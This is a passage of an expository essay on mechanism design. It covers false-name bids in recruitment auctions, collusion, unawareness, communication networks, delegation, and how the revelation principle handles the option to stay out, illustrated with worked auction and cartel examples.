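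Under the information diffusion mechanism, an honest Ann keeps the painting at a price of 2. If she instead has Eve bid 9, Eve's bid replaces Ann's as the highest apart from Ben's, so Ben wins at a price of 9 and Ann receives $9 - 2 = 7$. Ann can try this without knowing Ben's value. If she mistakenly has Eve bid 11, Eve wins and pays 10, while Ann receives 8 for recruiting Eve. Ann then has the painting, and her net gain is $4 + 8 - 10 = 2$, the same as from honesty.

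Under VCG, Eve is more useful to Ann as a link between Ann and Ben. News of the sale then can't reach Ben without both Ann and Eve, so the seller pays 8 to Ann and 6 to Eve. Each further invented link earns Ann another 6.

### Does the reduction survive?

Suppose first that invented people can do everything real ones can. Ann's reportable set then contains small networks, because she can add any number of invented people, choose a bid for each, and have them invite one another or any of her real contacts.

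The nested range condition still holds, because any report an agent could reach through two successive lies can also be reached with one. Someone who really knew Ben and Eve could hide Ben or invent a third person, but Ann can make either of those reports directly. Whatever she invents, she can only bring in real people she knows.

The earlier proof needs one change. In the direct mechanism, the seller asks each person for an honest report under one name. If Ann's dominant plan in the original game was to enter as three people, the seller adds the two extra names when simulating that game. If Ann instead reports both as herself and as Eve, the seller simulates a plan for each. But Ann could have carried out both plans from her own accounts in the original game, and her dominant plan was at least as good, so she gains nothing by lying.

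Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, prove this for auctions without recruitment, both in dominant strategies and in Bayesian equilibrium, as long as the mechanism treats all names alike. They point out that false names might not be bad in themselves if the outcome is good. In the example, Eve's bid of 9 even gets the painting to Ben, who values it most. But a designer can't achieve more by tolerating false names than by making them pointless. (The dominant-strategy version doesn't apply to Ann's trick with Eve, because Eve's best bid is just below Ben's, so Ann has no dominant strategy.)

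Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, had already considered bidders with a limited supply of names. In their model, a bidder's type includes the names she can use. She can leave some unused but can't use anyone else's, so names work like contacts that she can hide but not invent. A direct mechanism must then generally ask for names as well as values. They state that the revelation principle holds for such mechanisms and call the proof "rather straightforward", but don't write it out. They add that the seller can ask for values alone if the mechanism treats all names alike and the desired outcome doesn't depend on how many names each bidder has.

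A raffle with one ticket per email address breaks the last condition. If Ann has three addresses and Carl has one, she wins three quarters of the time. In a truthful version, the organizer has to ask people for their addresses and give Ann three tickets, so the raffle is no fairer.

### When a test might expose Eve

Now suppose the seller can sometimes detect invented people. The effect on the reduction depends on how the test works.

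Suppose each person can pass off one invented guest, but the seller would notice two. The reduction then fails, as it did when people could hide only one friend. The seller can reserve a private viewing for people with at least one real contact by admitting anyone who brings two guests. Someone with one real contact can bring that person and an invented guest, but someone with no contacts can't pass off two invented guests. If she instead admits anyone who reports one contact, people with none will invent one.

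The reduction can still hold if the test catches each invented guest independently. Suppose real guests always pass and invented ones pass half the time. The seller can again add on paper the guests a person would have invented, tossing a coin for each to decide whether it passes. Someone who invents a guest in the direct mechanism still has to get that guest past the real test, so his chances are the same as if he had invented all the guests himself. The seller must know the odds of passing, and they must be the same for everyone.

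Names may also cost money. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, treat ordinary mechanism design as the case where an extra name is infinitely expensive, and most work on false names as the case where it is free. In one of their examples, participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the names they enter. If the others have entered three names in total and each name costs 0.1, a participant nets 2.4 with one name, 3.8 with two, and a maximum of about 6.8 with 14.

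If inventing a name costs everyone the same, the seller can charge that amount for each name she adds on paper, and the simulation works as before. If the cost varies from person to person, it may separate types as the employer's exam did, and a free claim can't replace it.

### Fewer mechanisms stay truthful

Because of the reduction, a designer only needs to consider mechanisms in which people report honestly under one name. The reduction doesn't show how many such mechanisms exist. False names give people more lies to choose from, so a truthful mechanism has to satisfy more conditions.

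Yokoo and his co-authors call an auction *false-name-proof* if bidding one's true values under a single name is a dominant strategy. They show that VCG can fail to be false-name-proof when the seller offers two different goods. Suppose one bidder values each good at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival values the pair at 12 and has no use for a single good. Under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If she bids under two names, one for each good, she pays $12 - 7 = 5$ under each name, or 10 in total.

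Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of several different goods is always efficient. VCG is truthful and efficient when false names are impossible. When they are possible, it remains safe only in some cases, such as sales of identical units where each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

The loss is even clearer with a single item. Without false names, a designer can make any rule truthful by choosing the right payments, provided that a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. Even a pure lottery meets this condition. Pan and his co-authors consider rules that always sell the item, treat bidders alike and charge nothing to people who don't value it. If bidders can also use false names, the only such rule with truthful dominant strategies is the second-price auction with ties broken at random.

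More rules can still be implemented in Bayesian equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, the seller sets a ticket price that rises with the number of bids. If at least two people bid the ticket price or more, a lottery among them decides who buys at that price. Otherwise, the seller holds a second-price auction. With values uniform between 0 and 1, the ticket price is 1/2 for two bids and 2/3 for three. Against one honest rival, a bidder with value 0.9 expects to gain 0.425, and inventing a competitor who bids zero reduces this to 0.417. But if she knew that her rival had bid 0.6, inventing the competitor would raise her gain from 0.2 to 0.3, by pushing the ticket price above the rival's bid.

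### Recruitment auctions that resist false names

Chen and co-authors call a recruitment auction *Sybil-proof* if no buyer can ever gain by using false identities, misstating her bid or hiding contacts. A second-price auction among the seller's own contacts is Sybil-proof, but it excludes anyone those contacts could recruit.

To make use of recruits, the seller can look for people who must be real. Her own contacts are real. If Ann and Carl both invite Ben, he is real too, because an invented person can only be reached through whoever invented them. But running the information diffusion mechanism among only the people the seller can verify isn't truthful, because a buyer may gain by not inviting a rival. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a buyer who invites all her contacts wins at a price of 9, set by a rival whom another buyer also invited. If she doesn't invite him, the seller ignores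 him because the other buyer could have invented him, and the winner's price falls to 7.

Their *Sybil tax mechanism* lets everyone bid, but when it sets a recruiter's reward, it ignores bids from people she might have invented. Suppose Ann values the painting at 1 and knows both Ben, who bids 10, and Dora, who bids 6. Carl bids 2. Under either mechanism, Ben wins and pays 6. The information diffusion mechanism gives Ann 4 of this, but under the Sybil tax mechanism the seller keeps all 6, because Ann might have invented Dora.

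If Ann values the painting at 4, the Sybil tax mechanism sells it to her for 2, whereas the information diffusion mechanism would sell it to Ben. In general, the seller earns at least as much under the Sybil tax mechanism as under the information diffusion mechanism, but the winner's value is never higher and is sometimes lower. Unless the seller has outside evidence that certain recruits are real, only the winner gains, so recruiters have little reason to invite people.

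A second design, the *Sybil cluster mechanism*, restores some of the reward for recruiting. When several people could take credit for a recruit who must be real, it credits one of them at random. Suppose Ann's value is 4 and Carl also knows Ben and Dora. Ben always wins and pays 6. With probability 1/4, Ann gets credit for both recruits and receives 4, and with probability 1/4, Carl gets credit for both and receives 2. The seller keeps 4.5 on average, compared with 6 under the Sybil tax mechanism.

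In simulations with 100 buyers, both designs usually sold to someone whose value was close to the highest. Nobody in the simulations used false names, even in the auctions vulnerable to them, so the results don't show how much the protection helps. *Characterizations of Network Auctions and Generalizations of VCG* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes another truthful auction that resists false names and never loses money, again by giving up efficiency.

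Chen and his co-authors prove that no deterministic Sybil-proof auction can guarantee any positive fraction of the highest value if it is individually rational and never loses money. This result doesn't depend on false names, since the earlier example with Ann and Ben in a line already shows that a deterministic truthful auction with such a guarantee must sometimes lose money. Chen and his co-authors also prove that no Sybil-proof auction is best, since for each one, some other Sybil-proof auction does vastly better in some case. The better auction in their proof has a reserve price just below the highest value in that case, which a real seller could choose only by luck.

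The first of these results doesn't apply to the lottery auction by Zhang and colleagues, because that auction is random. It puts recruits in a line behind the people they depend on, and it is Sybil-proof on average if the line is ordered by distance from the seller, with ties broken at random. Invented people then always stand behind their inventor and can't move her forward. In the running example, inviting an Eve who bids 9 lowers Ann's expected payoff from 2.9 to about 2.3.

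Resistance to false names doesn't weaken the auction's efficiency guarantee. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the winner's expected value is still at least $v_{\max}^2/2$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest value.

If the seller has $k$ contacts, her expected revenue is at least $\frac{k-1}{k} \cdot \frac{v_{\max}^2}{2}$. She earns $v_{\max}^2/2$ unless the first person in line is the highest bidder or someone without whom that bidder would not have been invited. At most one of her contacts fits that description, and each contact comes first with probability $1/k$. With only one contact, she may earn nothing.

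These guarantees hold only if buyers don't mind risk and the seller knows the highest possible value. For sales of several items, Zhang and his co-authors offer one auction with an efficiency guarantee and another that resists false names, but none with both properties.

### Why joint lies are a different matter

Eve has no preferences of her own, so Ann alone decides whether to lie through her, and the condition that Ann can't gain by deviating covers such lies. If Ann conspires with Ben, both change their strategies at once, but equilibrium only ensures that neither gains by changing alone. The simulation turns each joint lie into a joint deviation in the original game, so the direct mechanism resists conspiracies if the original game does, but the revelation principle doesn't guarantee that either does.

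The Sybil tax mechanism shows the difference. When Ann's value is 1, she gets nothing whether or not she invites Dora, but Ben pays 6 if Dora comes and 2 if she doesn't. Ben and Ann therefore both gain if he pays her 1 not to invite Dora. Zhang and Tang (2023), in *A Truthful Referral Auction Over Networks*, give a general version of this problem. If the seller collects more than the highest bid from outside the winner's branch of the network (Carl's 2 in this example), the person at the head of that branch can gain by joining with her recruits and posing as a single buyer.

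An auction can resist conspiracies without resisting false names. In an example from Yokoo and his co-authors, a seller offers an item at a fixed price and chooses at random among those willing to pay it. No group can gain by misstating its values, but one person can gain by entering several times.

They also give an example of the reverse, in which two bidders compete for two goods under VCG. One values the goods at 10 and 9, the other at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. False names don't help here. If both bidders are honest, each gets their favourite good, pays 8 and gains 2. If both claim to want only their favourite, each pays nothing and gains 10.

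Unlike Ann and Eve, real conspirators generally want different things, as Pan and his co-authors note. They may also lie to one another about their values or disagree about how to divide the gains. Zhang and his co-authors set these problems aside by assuming that conspirators are connected in the network, value the item equally and care only about their total payoff.

Under those assumptions, they make their lottery auction resistant to collusion by changing the fee that the first person in line pays the seller. The fee now depends only on bids from people who have no connection to that person except through the seller. This fee is the seller's only income, so she earns nothing if the bidders are all connected to one another without going through her.

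## Can a static mechanism cover people the designer does not know or cannot contact?

In the auctions described so far, the seller had never heard of Ben, but her rules covered him anyway, and he could send her his own bid once Ann invited him. Rules that cover unknown bidders are usually easy to write, unless the sale depends on something that the seller or the bidders have never thought of. Running the auction is harder if Ben can bid only through Ann, because she can then read his bid, change it or fail to pass it on.

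### Rules for whoever turns up

The rule "the painting goes to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid" is complete for any number of people, whatever their names. The seller can imagine a long list of possible names, choose an outcome for every combination of reports, and ignore anyone who has not been invited.

If bidders have dominant strategies, the designer doesn't need to know how likely anyone is to turn up. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the mediator must also know how many rivals each bidder expects. With uniform values, a bidder in a first-price auction bids half her value if she expects one rival and two thirds if she expects two. The number she expects may depend on what she infers from the invitation.

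*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) studies a deeper kind of ignorance, in which someone has never thought of a possibility. Its example is a building site near a railway station, where the diggers may or may not find an unexploded wartime bomb. Telling the buyer this rules nothing out, so it conveys no information in the usual sense. But it lets a buyer who had never thought of bombs ask each contractor what the delay would cost.

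The paper contrasts unawareness with a model by Maskin and Tirole in which agents can't describe future events in advance but know exactly what payoffs might result. The seller's ignorance of Ben is closer to that model. She can't name him, but she knows that somebody might bid 10 and what she would do if they did.

### When a bidder has not thought of something

An ordinary second-price auction works badly when a bidder is unaware of something that affects her value. In one of Pram and Schipper's examples, the first bidder values an object at 2. The second thinks it is worth 1 to her, but would value it at 3 if she were aware of something that only the first has thought of. If he keeps quiet, he wins at a price of 1 and gains 1. If he mentions it, she outbids him and he gains nothing. He therefore has the same reason to hide the idea that Ann has to hide a person.

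Pram and Schipper's solution is to let people add to their reports:

1. Each agent reports a type in as much detail as they wish.
2. A mediator collects everything that the reports mention and announces it to everyone.
3. The agents fill in the new details without changing what they have already reported. The last two steps repeat until nobody has anything to add.
4. The mediator chooses the efficient outcome, given the final reports.

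Suppose two contractors bid for a job that involves three items, and each has overlooked one of them:

| | Item a | Item b | Item c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1, first report | 23 | 41 | – | 64 |
| Contractor 2, first report | – | 38 | 29 | 67 |
| Contractor 1, second report | 23 | 41 | 16 | 80 |
| Contractor 2, second report | 19 | 38 | 29 | 86 |

If the buyer paid the second-lowest bid after one round, contractor 1 would get the job for 67 and then find that it costs him 80. After two rounds, he gets it for 86.

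The payments follow VCG, with an extra reward for anyone who is the first, and at that point the only one, to report everything that ends up on the common list. Neither contractor qualifies, because each missed an item. In the general version, the other agents share the cost of the reward, so the mechanism doesn't need outside money, but some of them may regret taking part. In the two-bidder auction, the reward has to be at least 1 to get the first bidder to speak up. The second bidder pays it, which uses up her gain of $3 - 2 = 1$. In the procurement version, the buyer pays the reward.

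At every point, being honest is then the agent's best choice as far as he can foresee. Pram and Schipper's *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025) adds that the process needs at most three stages. A single stage isn't enough, because contractor 1 can't report a cost for an item he hasn't thought of. He also can't give the mediator a plan for that case, and the usual simulation needs a plan for every case.

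In a 2023 draft, Pram and Schipper nevertheless report that a version of the revelation principle holds. People can hide what they are aware of but can't pretend to be types they have never thought of, much as Ann can hide contacts but not invent them. Pram and Schipper think the principle has limited use here, because a designer can hardly promise particular outcomes for types she hasn't thought of herself. She can still promise a property, such as efficiency given whatever comes up, and a court could check afterwards whether she kept the promise.

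Their set of agents is fixed from the start, but recruitment can raise the same problem. Suppose Carl mentions that the painting's frame is valuable, and Ann realises that a furniture dealer she knows might want it. The seller then needs a second round of invitations if Ann had invited only people who like paintings, but not if she had already invited everyone she knows. A seller who cares about revenue has less theory to draw on, since *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) describes the extension to optimal mechanisms with several agents as an open problem.

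### When Ann carries Ben's bid

Now suppose everyone is aware of every possibility, but Ben can reach the seller only through Ann. The earlier proofs assume that Ann can prevent Ben from bidding but can't change his bid. If she can change it, both of the main recruitment auctions are no longer truthful.

Under VCG, Ann receives 8 when Ben bids 10. If she changes his bid to 1,000, he still wins and pays 4, but she receives 998. The information diffusion mechanism can also be manipulated this way. If Ann also knows Dora and raises Dora's bid from 6 to 9, Ann receives 7 instead of 4, the same as when she invented Eve.

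Renou and Tomala (2012), in *Mechanism design and communication networks*, work out which networks avoid this kind of problem. The agents and the designer are points in a network, and a link from one to another is a secure channel, so the only people who can read, alter or block a message on its way are those who relay it.

Their theorem says that every incentive-compatible rule is implementable on a network, in all the environments described below, if and only if the network meets two conditions:

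- *Strong connectedness*: from every agent, a chain of links leads to the designer, with each link carrying messages towards her.
- *Weak 2-connectedness*: every agent either has a direct link to the designer or has two paths to her with nobody in common along the way. These paths may include links that carry messages only in the wrong direction.

The theorem concerns Bayesian equilibrium and holds for two classes of environment. In the first, values are private, agents' types are independent, and everyone shares the same beliefs about those types. In the second, everyone considers one outcome worse than all the others, and beliefs and values are unrestricted. A network that fails the conditions may still work for some rules, but not for all.

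### A chain

Suppose the seller wants to hold a viewing on whichever day Ben prefers, Saturday or Sunday. Ann always prefers Saturday, and Ben can reach the seller only through her. If Ben could contact the seller directly, the seller could ask him which day he prefers.

No set of messages works if they must go through Ann. The viewing can fall on Sunday only if some message from Ann leads to Sunday. But Ann can always send a message that leads to Saturday instead, so she never sends the one that leads to Sunday. Renou and Tomala use this argument, with different outcomes, to show why the second condition is necessary.

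The seller could pay Ann exactly enough to make up for a Sunday viewing, so that she has no reason to lie. But this changes the original rule, which had no payment, and it requires the seller to know how much Ann dislikes Sundays.

### Two separate paths

Now suppose that Carl can send messages to the seller and to Ben, though Ben can't send any to Carl. Ben still has only one way to get a message out, but the network is now weakly 2-connected. Everyone believes that Ben prefers Saturday with probability 1/3. Renou and Tomala's method, with whole numbers in place of their continuous ones, works like this:

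1. Carl picks 0, 1 or 2 at random and sends it to both Ben and the seller. This number is the key.
2. Ben picks 0 if he prefers Saturday. If he prefers Sunday, he picks 1 or 2 at random.
3. He adds the key, subtracts 3 if the total is 3 or more, and gives the result to Ann.
4. Ann passes it to the seller, who subtracts the key, adding 3 if the result is negative. She chooses Saturday if she gets 0 and Sunday otherwise.

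If Ben prefers Sunday and picks 2, and the key is also 2, Ann receives 1. The seller works back to 2 and chooses Sunday. Ann would prefer to change the message, but she doesn't know the key. Any number she sends leads to Saturday for exactly one of three equally likely keys, so her chance of getting Saturday is 1/3 whether or not she lies. Carl can't gain by sending the two of them different keys either, because he doesn't know which number Ben picked.

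Encryption keeps Ann from learning what Ben wants, and the probabilities make her indifferent between honesty and tampering. Encryption also protects other parts of the mechanism, because Ann might change her own report if she knew Ben's.

The method fails if people hold different beliefs. Ann might prefer Sunday and think Ben has a two-thirds chance of preferring Saturday. She could then ignore his number and always send the same one, which would cut the chance of Saturday, as she sees it, to one third. The method also fails if Ann's preferences depend on Ben's. If she wants to avoid him, she prefers whichever day he doesn't, and she can sometimes get it by tampering.

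If the seller can threaten a sufficiently bad outcome, she can use another method that also works in these cases. Carl sends Ben and the seller a long list of keys. Ben encrypts his preference with one key, replaces that key with the result, and gives the list to Ann without telling her which entry he replaced. The seller compares the list she gets from Ann with Carl's. If they differ in exactly one place, she decrypts that entry. Otherwise, she imposes the bad outcome. With 100 keys, Ann has about one chance in a hundred of altering the entry Ben replaced. Renou and Tomala note that the bad outcome only has to be at least as bad for everyone as anything the rule might produce. Cancelling the sale is bad enough if the rule never leaves a bidder worse off than no sale would.

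Some rules don't need encryption. In a second-price auction, Ben can tell both Ann and Carl his bid, and the seller can use the higher of the two figures they report. If Ann understates Ben's bid, the seller uses Carl's figure instead. Overstating it can only make Ann less likely to win or raise the price she pays. But Renou and Tomala show that without randomisation, only a network that lets everyone contact the designer directly can support every incentive-compatible rule.

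*Robust communication on networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020) studies a stronger guarantee for one sender and one receiver. Communication must work whatever the intermediaries want and even after one of them has interfered. The paper also finds that this requires either a direct link or two separate paths between the sender and the receiver.

### What a private line changes

Requiring two separate paths to Ben is awkward for recruitment, because Ann loses her reward under VCG or the information diffusion mechanism if Carl can reach Ben too. So unless Ben can communicate privately with the designer, Ann can tamper with his bid if only she can reach him, and she gets no reward for recruiting him if Carl can also reach him.

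The theorem also assumes a fixed network that the designer knows. A seller who expects a message from Ben can cancel the sale if it doesn't arrive. But a seller who has never heard of Ben can't tell that his message is missing, so encryption doesn't give Ann a reason to invite him, even though it protects his message.

Once Ben can write to the seller himself, he meets both conditions no matter what the rest of the network looks like. Ann can then choose only whether to invite him, and the earlier proof for hidden contacts applies. But because Ann tells him about the sale, she could give him a false address and pose as the seller. He therefore needs an independent way to check where to send his bid.

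A signature can sometimes replace the private line. Suppose Ben has no recruits of his own and sends his bid through Ann, signed so that she can read or drop it but not change it. Dropping it has the same effect as not inviting him. If honest bidding and inviting are dominant for Ann, they are best for her whatever Ben bids, so she gains nothing by reading his bid first. But the seller must be able to recognise Ben's signature, or Ann could write a bid herself and sign it "Ben".

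Organisations sometimes avoid private lines on purpose. Renou and Tomala quote an argument by Friebel and Raith that making employees communicate through their superiors can encourage those superiors to recruit good people. A manager who fears that a talented recruit will bypass her may prefer to hire a weaker one. A designer who can keep promises can prevent this without closing the private line, by promising in advance to ignore what she hears on it.

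### When the participants run the mechanism themselves

A mechanism may leave more to interested parties than passing on messages. *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2004) considers computer networks without a trusted centre, where the participants also work out the result. It distinguishes between revealing information about oneself, passing on messages and carrying out computations.

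They call a design *faithful* if following all its instructions is an *ex post Nash equilibrium*. This means that no participant would gain by deviating alone, even if they knew everyone else's private information. A design is faithful if it meets three requirements:

- The corresponding centralised mechanism has truthful dominant strategies.
- Nobody can gain by mishandling messages, whatever else they do, as long as the others follow the instructions.
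- Nobody can gain by falsifying computations, under the same condition.

The result is weaker than a dominant-strategy result because the participants now carry out the mechanism as well as take part in it. Honest bidding may be best for Ann whatever Carl bids, but probably not if Carl also calculates who won and gets it wrong.

Their main example is internet routing. Each network has a cost of carrying other networks' traffic, and the mechanism finds the cheapest routes and pays the carriers using VCG. Every neighbour of a network repeats that network's calculations, using copies of the messages the network received. A trusted bank compares the results and can hold up the process until they match. If a network later cheats on payments, the bank fines it slightly more than the amount at stake.

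This design still needs a trusted bank and a way to send it signed messages. It also assumes that removing any one participant would not cut off any other, which is Renou and Tomala's second condition for networks with two-way links. The chain from Ben through Ann to the seller fails this condition. Only Ben could check what Ann does with his bid, and he would have to send any complaint through Ann.

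### Leaving Ben to Ann

The seller could also contract with Ann alone and leave her to deal with Ben. Suppose Ann is a dealer who doesn't want the painting herself. Ben's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and only he knows it. If the seller could approach him directly, she would ask for 50 and earn 25 on average.

If the seller instead charges Ann a fixed amount whenever Ben buys, the best amount is again 50. But Ann asks Ben for 75, he buys only a quarter of the time, and the seller earns 12.5 on average. If the seller can see what Ben pays, she can require Ann to ask for 50 and hand over the money, perhaps for a small commission. Or she can sell the painting to Ann before Ann approaches Ben. Ann would pay up to 25, because she expects to earn that much by reselling it at 50.

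Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, find that the person at the top can delegate contracting without being worse off if there is enough monitoring of what each agent contributes and contracts are made in a particular order. These conditions are generally also necessary.

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997) point out that the revelation principle assumes free, comprehensive contracts and unlimited capacity to process information. They identify circumstances in which delegation does better than central contracting because its flexibility outweighs the loss of control.

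Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2008), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Communication*, compare centralized and delegated contracting when people can exchange only a limited number of messages before a deadline. If the limits are the same for both, delegated contracting can't do better, because the person at the top could route messages through the manager in the same way and write both contracts herself. Mookherjee and Tsumagari argue that some earlier papers found otherwise because their models implicitly allowed more communication under delegation. Letting agents decide how much to produce is still worthwhile, because even after all the messages they know more about their own costs than anyone else does.

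This comparison assumes that the designer (here, the seller) can offer everyone a contract. If she can't reach Ben, she can't offer him the terms that Ann would, and delegation may be her only option.

### Lancashire's claim

*Beyond Hurwicz* (Lancashire, 2026) claims that some mechanisms outside the revelation principle can achieve what no direct mechanism can. It considers systems with no outside authority to punish cheating, so the users must pay for their own security. One example is a blockchain, a shared record that its users maintain.

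Let $S$ be the level of security, $K(S)$ its cost, and $R(S, \tau)$ the remaining risk of cheating when the level of trust is $\tau$. The best level of security minimises

$$K(S) + R(S, \tau)$$

and is lower when people trust one another more. To find it, a direct mechanism would have to ask people about trust. Lancashire argues that the answers would be worthless, because someone who wants weaker security in order to cheat will also claim to be trusting.

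Lancashire's alternative is to adjust the system's security in response to what users do, which doesn't require knowing why they do it. If security is excessive, some users will save money by making private deals outside the system's protection. If it is too weak, they will avoid such deals and demand more protection.

The main assumption Lancashire drops is that a trustworthy mediator carries out the rules as promised. Pram and Schipper cite Bester and Strausz, who show that the revelation principle may fail when the designer can't commit. Users without a trusted operator may therefore need an indirect mechanism. Lancashire also assumes that people face uncertainty to which they can't assign probabilities, so the expected payoffs in the usual proof aren't defined.

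The argument that nobody can report trust is weaker, because the usual simulation works for lies about trust just as it does for a bidder's lies about her value. If trusting and distrustful users would choose different deals, a mediator could ask each user which kind they are and make that choice for them. A liar would get only what they could have had by imitating the other kind. If both kinds would choose the same deals, observing their choices would reveal nothing about trust either. So the lack of a mediator, rather than anything special about trust, rules out the direct mechanism.

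The sources that Lancashire cites don't support the broader claim either. Lancashire lists Renou and Tomala's communication networks among the techniques that block reduction to a direct mechanism. But Renou and Tomala use the revelation principle to show that no network can implement more than direct reporting can, and then ask which networks can implement as much. Lancashire also cites Attar's work on private disclosures. The latest version (2025), whose co-authors include Mariotti and Pavan, concerns competing designers and establishes a new revelation principle for that setting.

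A counterexample would need a specific rule, a mechanism with an equilibrium that produces that rule, and a proof that no truthful direct mechanism does. Green and Laffont provided all of this in an example with three types and two outcomes. Lancashire deliberately avoids describing equilibria, arguing that any formal model of trust would bring back the problem. Lancashire gives a blockchain design called Saito as a practical example but does not prove that it has an equilibrium with the desired properties.

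## Can the choice to stay out be treated as one more report?

The choice to stay out can usually be treated as one more report. A seller can have everyone report and then give those who would have stayed out what they would have had outside. The method needs care if others learn something when a person stays out, if joining costs money, or if someone else is also making offers.

The proof for hidden contacts assumed that everyone who hears about the sale responds. But Ann may invite Ben and find that he isn't interested.

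### Nobody invited Ben, or Ben said no

If nobody invites Ben, he can't take part and has no decision to make. Individual rationality compares taking part with staying out, so it doesn't apply to him. If Ann invites him and he declines, his choice may depend on how much he values the painting. That choice is part of his strategy, so the mediator has to simulate it too.

Suppose the seller offers the painting at a fixed price of 6, and Ben, who values it at 5, ignores the offer. In the direct version, he reports 5, and the seller gives him nothing and charges him nothing. More generally, we can add a move called "no" to the original game, so that each type's plan includes whether to play it. When someone reports a type whose plan is "no", the mediator simulates the original game with "no" as that person's move.

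Write $U_i(t_i)$ for the payoff that type $t_i$ gets in the original equilibrium and $o_i(t_i)$ for what it would get by staying out. Since this type could have said no,

$$U_i(t_i) \ \ge\ o_i(t_i)$$

The direct mechanism also gives the type $U_i(t_i)$, so joining and reporting honestly is at least as good as staying out. This is the individual rationality constraint, which designers who use direct mechanisms add to the constraints that make honest reporting optimal.

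The choice to stay out can easily be treated as a report when agents recruit. If Ben's plan is to decline, the seller records him as inviting nobody and ignores the people he really invited. A recruitment auction may not need a separate option to stay out, because a buyer can bid zero and invite nobody, which is the same as staying away if a loser without recruits pays nothing.

The argument assumes that $o_i$ is the same in the direct mechanism as in the original game, that the act of reporting does not lower an agent's payoff, and that the seller can reproduce the effects of a refusal. If Ben's alternative is another sale the same afternoon, he must be able to report and still get there in time.

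### A refusal can reveal information

In the simplest models, $o_i$ is a constant. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) studies cases where people who fail to agree then play another game, so their payoffs depend on what the refusal revealed.

In their main example, two firms vote on whether to form a cartel. Each privately knows its cost per unit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If either votes no, they compete by choosing outputs simultaneously, and the price is 1 minus total output. Under the proposed cartel, only the lower-cost firm produces, and the two divide the revenue so that reporting costs honestly is worthwhile.

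If a veto revealed nothing, both firms would always accept, because even the type with the least to gain, whose cost is about 0.22, expects 0.0999 from the cartel and 0.093 from competition. But a low-cost firm benefits if its rival knows that its costs are low, because the rival then produces less. Cramton and Palfrey ask whether some group of types would gain by vetoing if the rival believed that the vetoer belonged to that group, while all other types would still prefer the cartel. Firms with costs up to 0.444 form such a group, so the cartel fails the test.

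Inferences from a veto can also help the designer. Suppose a proposal requires any firm that produces at all to produce some small minimum amount. A high-cost firm would like to produce less than that, and would veto the proposal if doing so revealed nothing. But a veto reveals that the firm's costs are high, so its rival expands, and the firm no longer gains by vetoing.

Cramton and Palfrey change the participation constraint but still use the revelation principle, and they consider only mechanisms that every type accepts.

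### An outcome that requires a refusal

*Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* (Celik and Peters, 2011) shows that this can leave out some outcomes. Its example also has two competing firms, and the price is again 1 minus total output. Firm 1's unit cost is 0.7, as everyone knows. Firm 2's is either 0.65 or 1, with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. If its cost is 1, firm 2 produces nothing when the firms compete.

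Firm 1's profit from competing depends on what it believes about firm 2. With profits multiplied by 10,000, the results are:

| Firm 1's belief about firm 2 | Firm 1's output | Output of a low-cost firm 2 | Firm 1's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly high-cost | 0.150 | 0.100 | 225.00 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.121 | 0.114 | 147.45 |
| Certainly low-cost | 0.083 | 0.133 | 69.44 |

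If firm 1 will learn firm 2's cost before they compete, it expects the average of 225 and 69.44, which is 147.22. It does slightly better without learning the cost, because firm 2 would know that firm 1 had learned it, and a low-cost firm 2 would then produce 0.133 instead of 0.114.

Now a third party proposes a contract under which firm 1 shuts down, while firm 2 produces 0.175 and pays firm 1 69.44. The firms decide simultaneously whether to accept, and then see each other's decisions. Unless both accept, they compete. In one equilibrium:

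- A low-cost firm 2 accepts and earns 236.81. If it refused, firm 1 would take it for a high-cost firm and produce 0.15, leaving it with 100.
- A high-cost firm 2 refuses, because the contract would make it sell at a loss. Firm 1 then has the market to itself and earns 225.
- Firm 1 accepts. It expects 147.22 either way, since firm 2's decision reveals its cost whatever firm 1 does.

In the direct version, firm 2 reports its cost, and the mechanism sets the same outputs and payment as before. Both types of firm 2 now accept, so firm 1 learns nothing about firm 2's cost from its acceptance. If firm 1 refuses and competes without knowing that cost, it expects 147.45. The mechanism offers it only 147.22, so it will refuse.

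The difference is tiny, but the reduction still fails, because no mechanism that every type of firm 2 accepts can leave firm 1 with less than 147.45. A designer might well want firm 1 to get less, since the contract always gives production to the cheaper firm and leaves firm 2 more of the profit than any universally accepted mechanism could.

The step that fails is the assumption that $o_i$ stays the same. Firm 2's refusals had been lowering firm 1's outside payoff, and the direct mechanism removes them. To see how far they can lower it, let $\beta$ be firm 1's initial probability that firm 2 has low costs, and let $\pi_1(\beta)$ be its expected profit from competing with that belief. Firm 2's decision moves the belief to $\beta_k$ with probability $\lambda_k$, and these beliefs must average out to $\beta$. The lowest possible outside payoff is therefore

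$$\min \sum_k \lambda_k\, \pi_1(\beta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \lambda_k \beta_k = \beta$$

In the example, this is 146.88. To reach it, a high-cost firm 2 would have to accept a quarter of the time, so that acceptance raises the probability of low costs to 0.8. Celik and Peters prove that direct mechanisms are enough if information about the others can't lower anyone's payoff in this way. The example meets this condition if firm 1 starts out at least 80% sure that firm 2 has low costs.

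A more powerful mediator could also make the direct version work. Celik and Peters mention a model by Dequiedt in which a mechanism can still send messages after someone rejects it. If the mediator published firm 2's report even when firm 1 refused, firm 1 would again expect 147.22 from refusing. In a model by Myerson, the contract can even require a firm that accepts to flood the market if the other refuses, which reduces the refuser's profit to zero. But the accepting firm would rather not do so, and Celik and Peters require each firm's behaviour after a refusal to be in its own interest.

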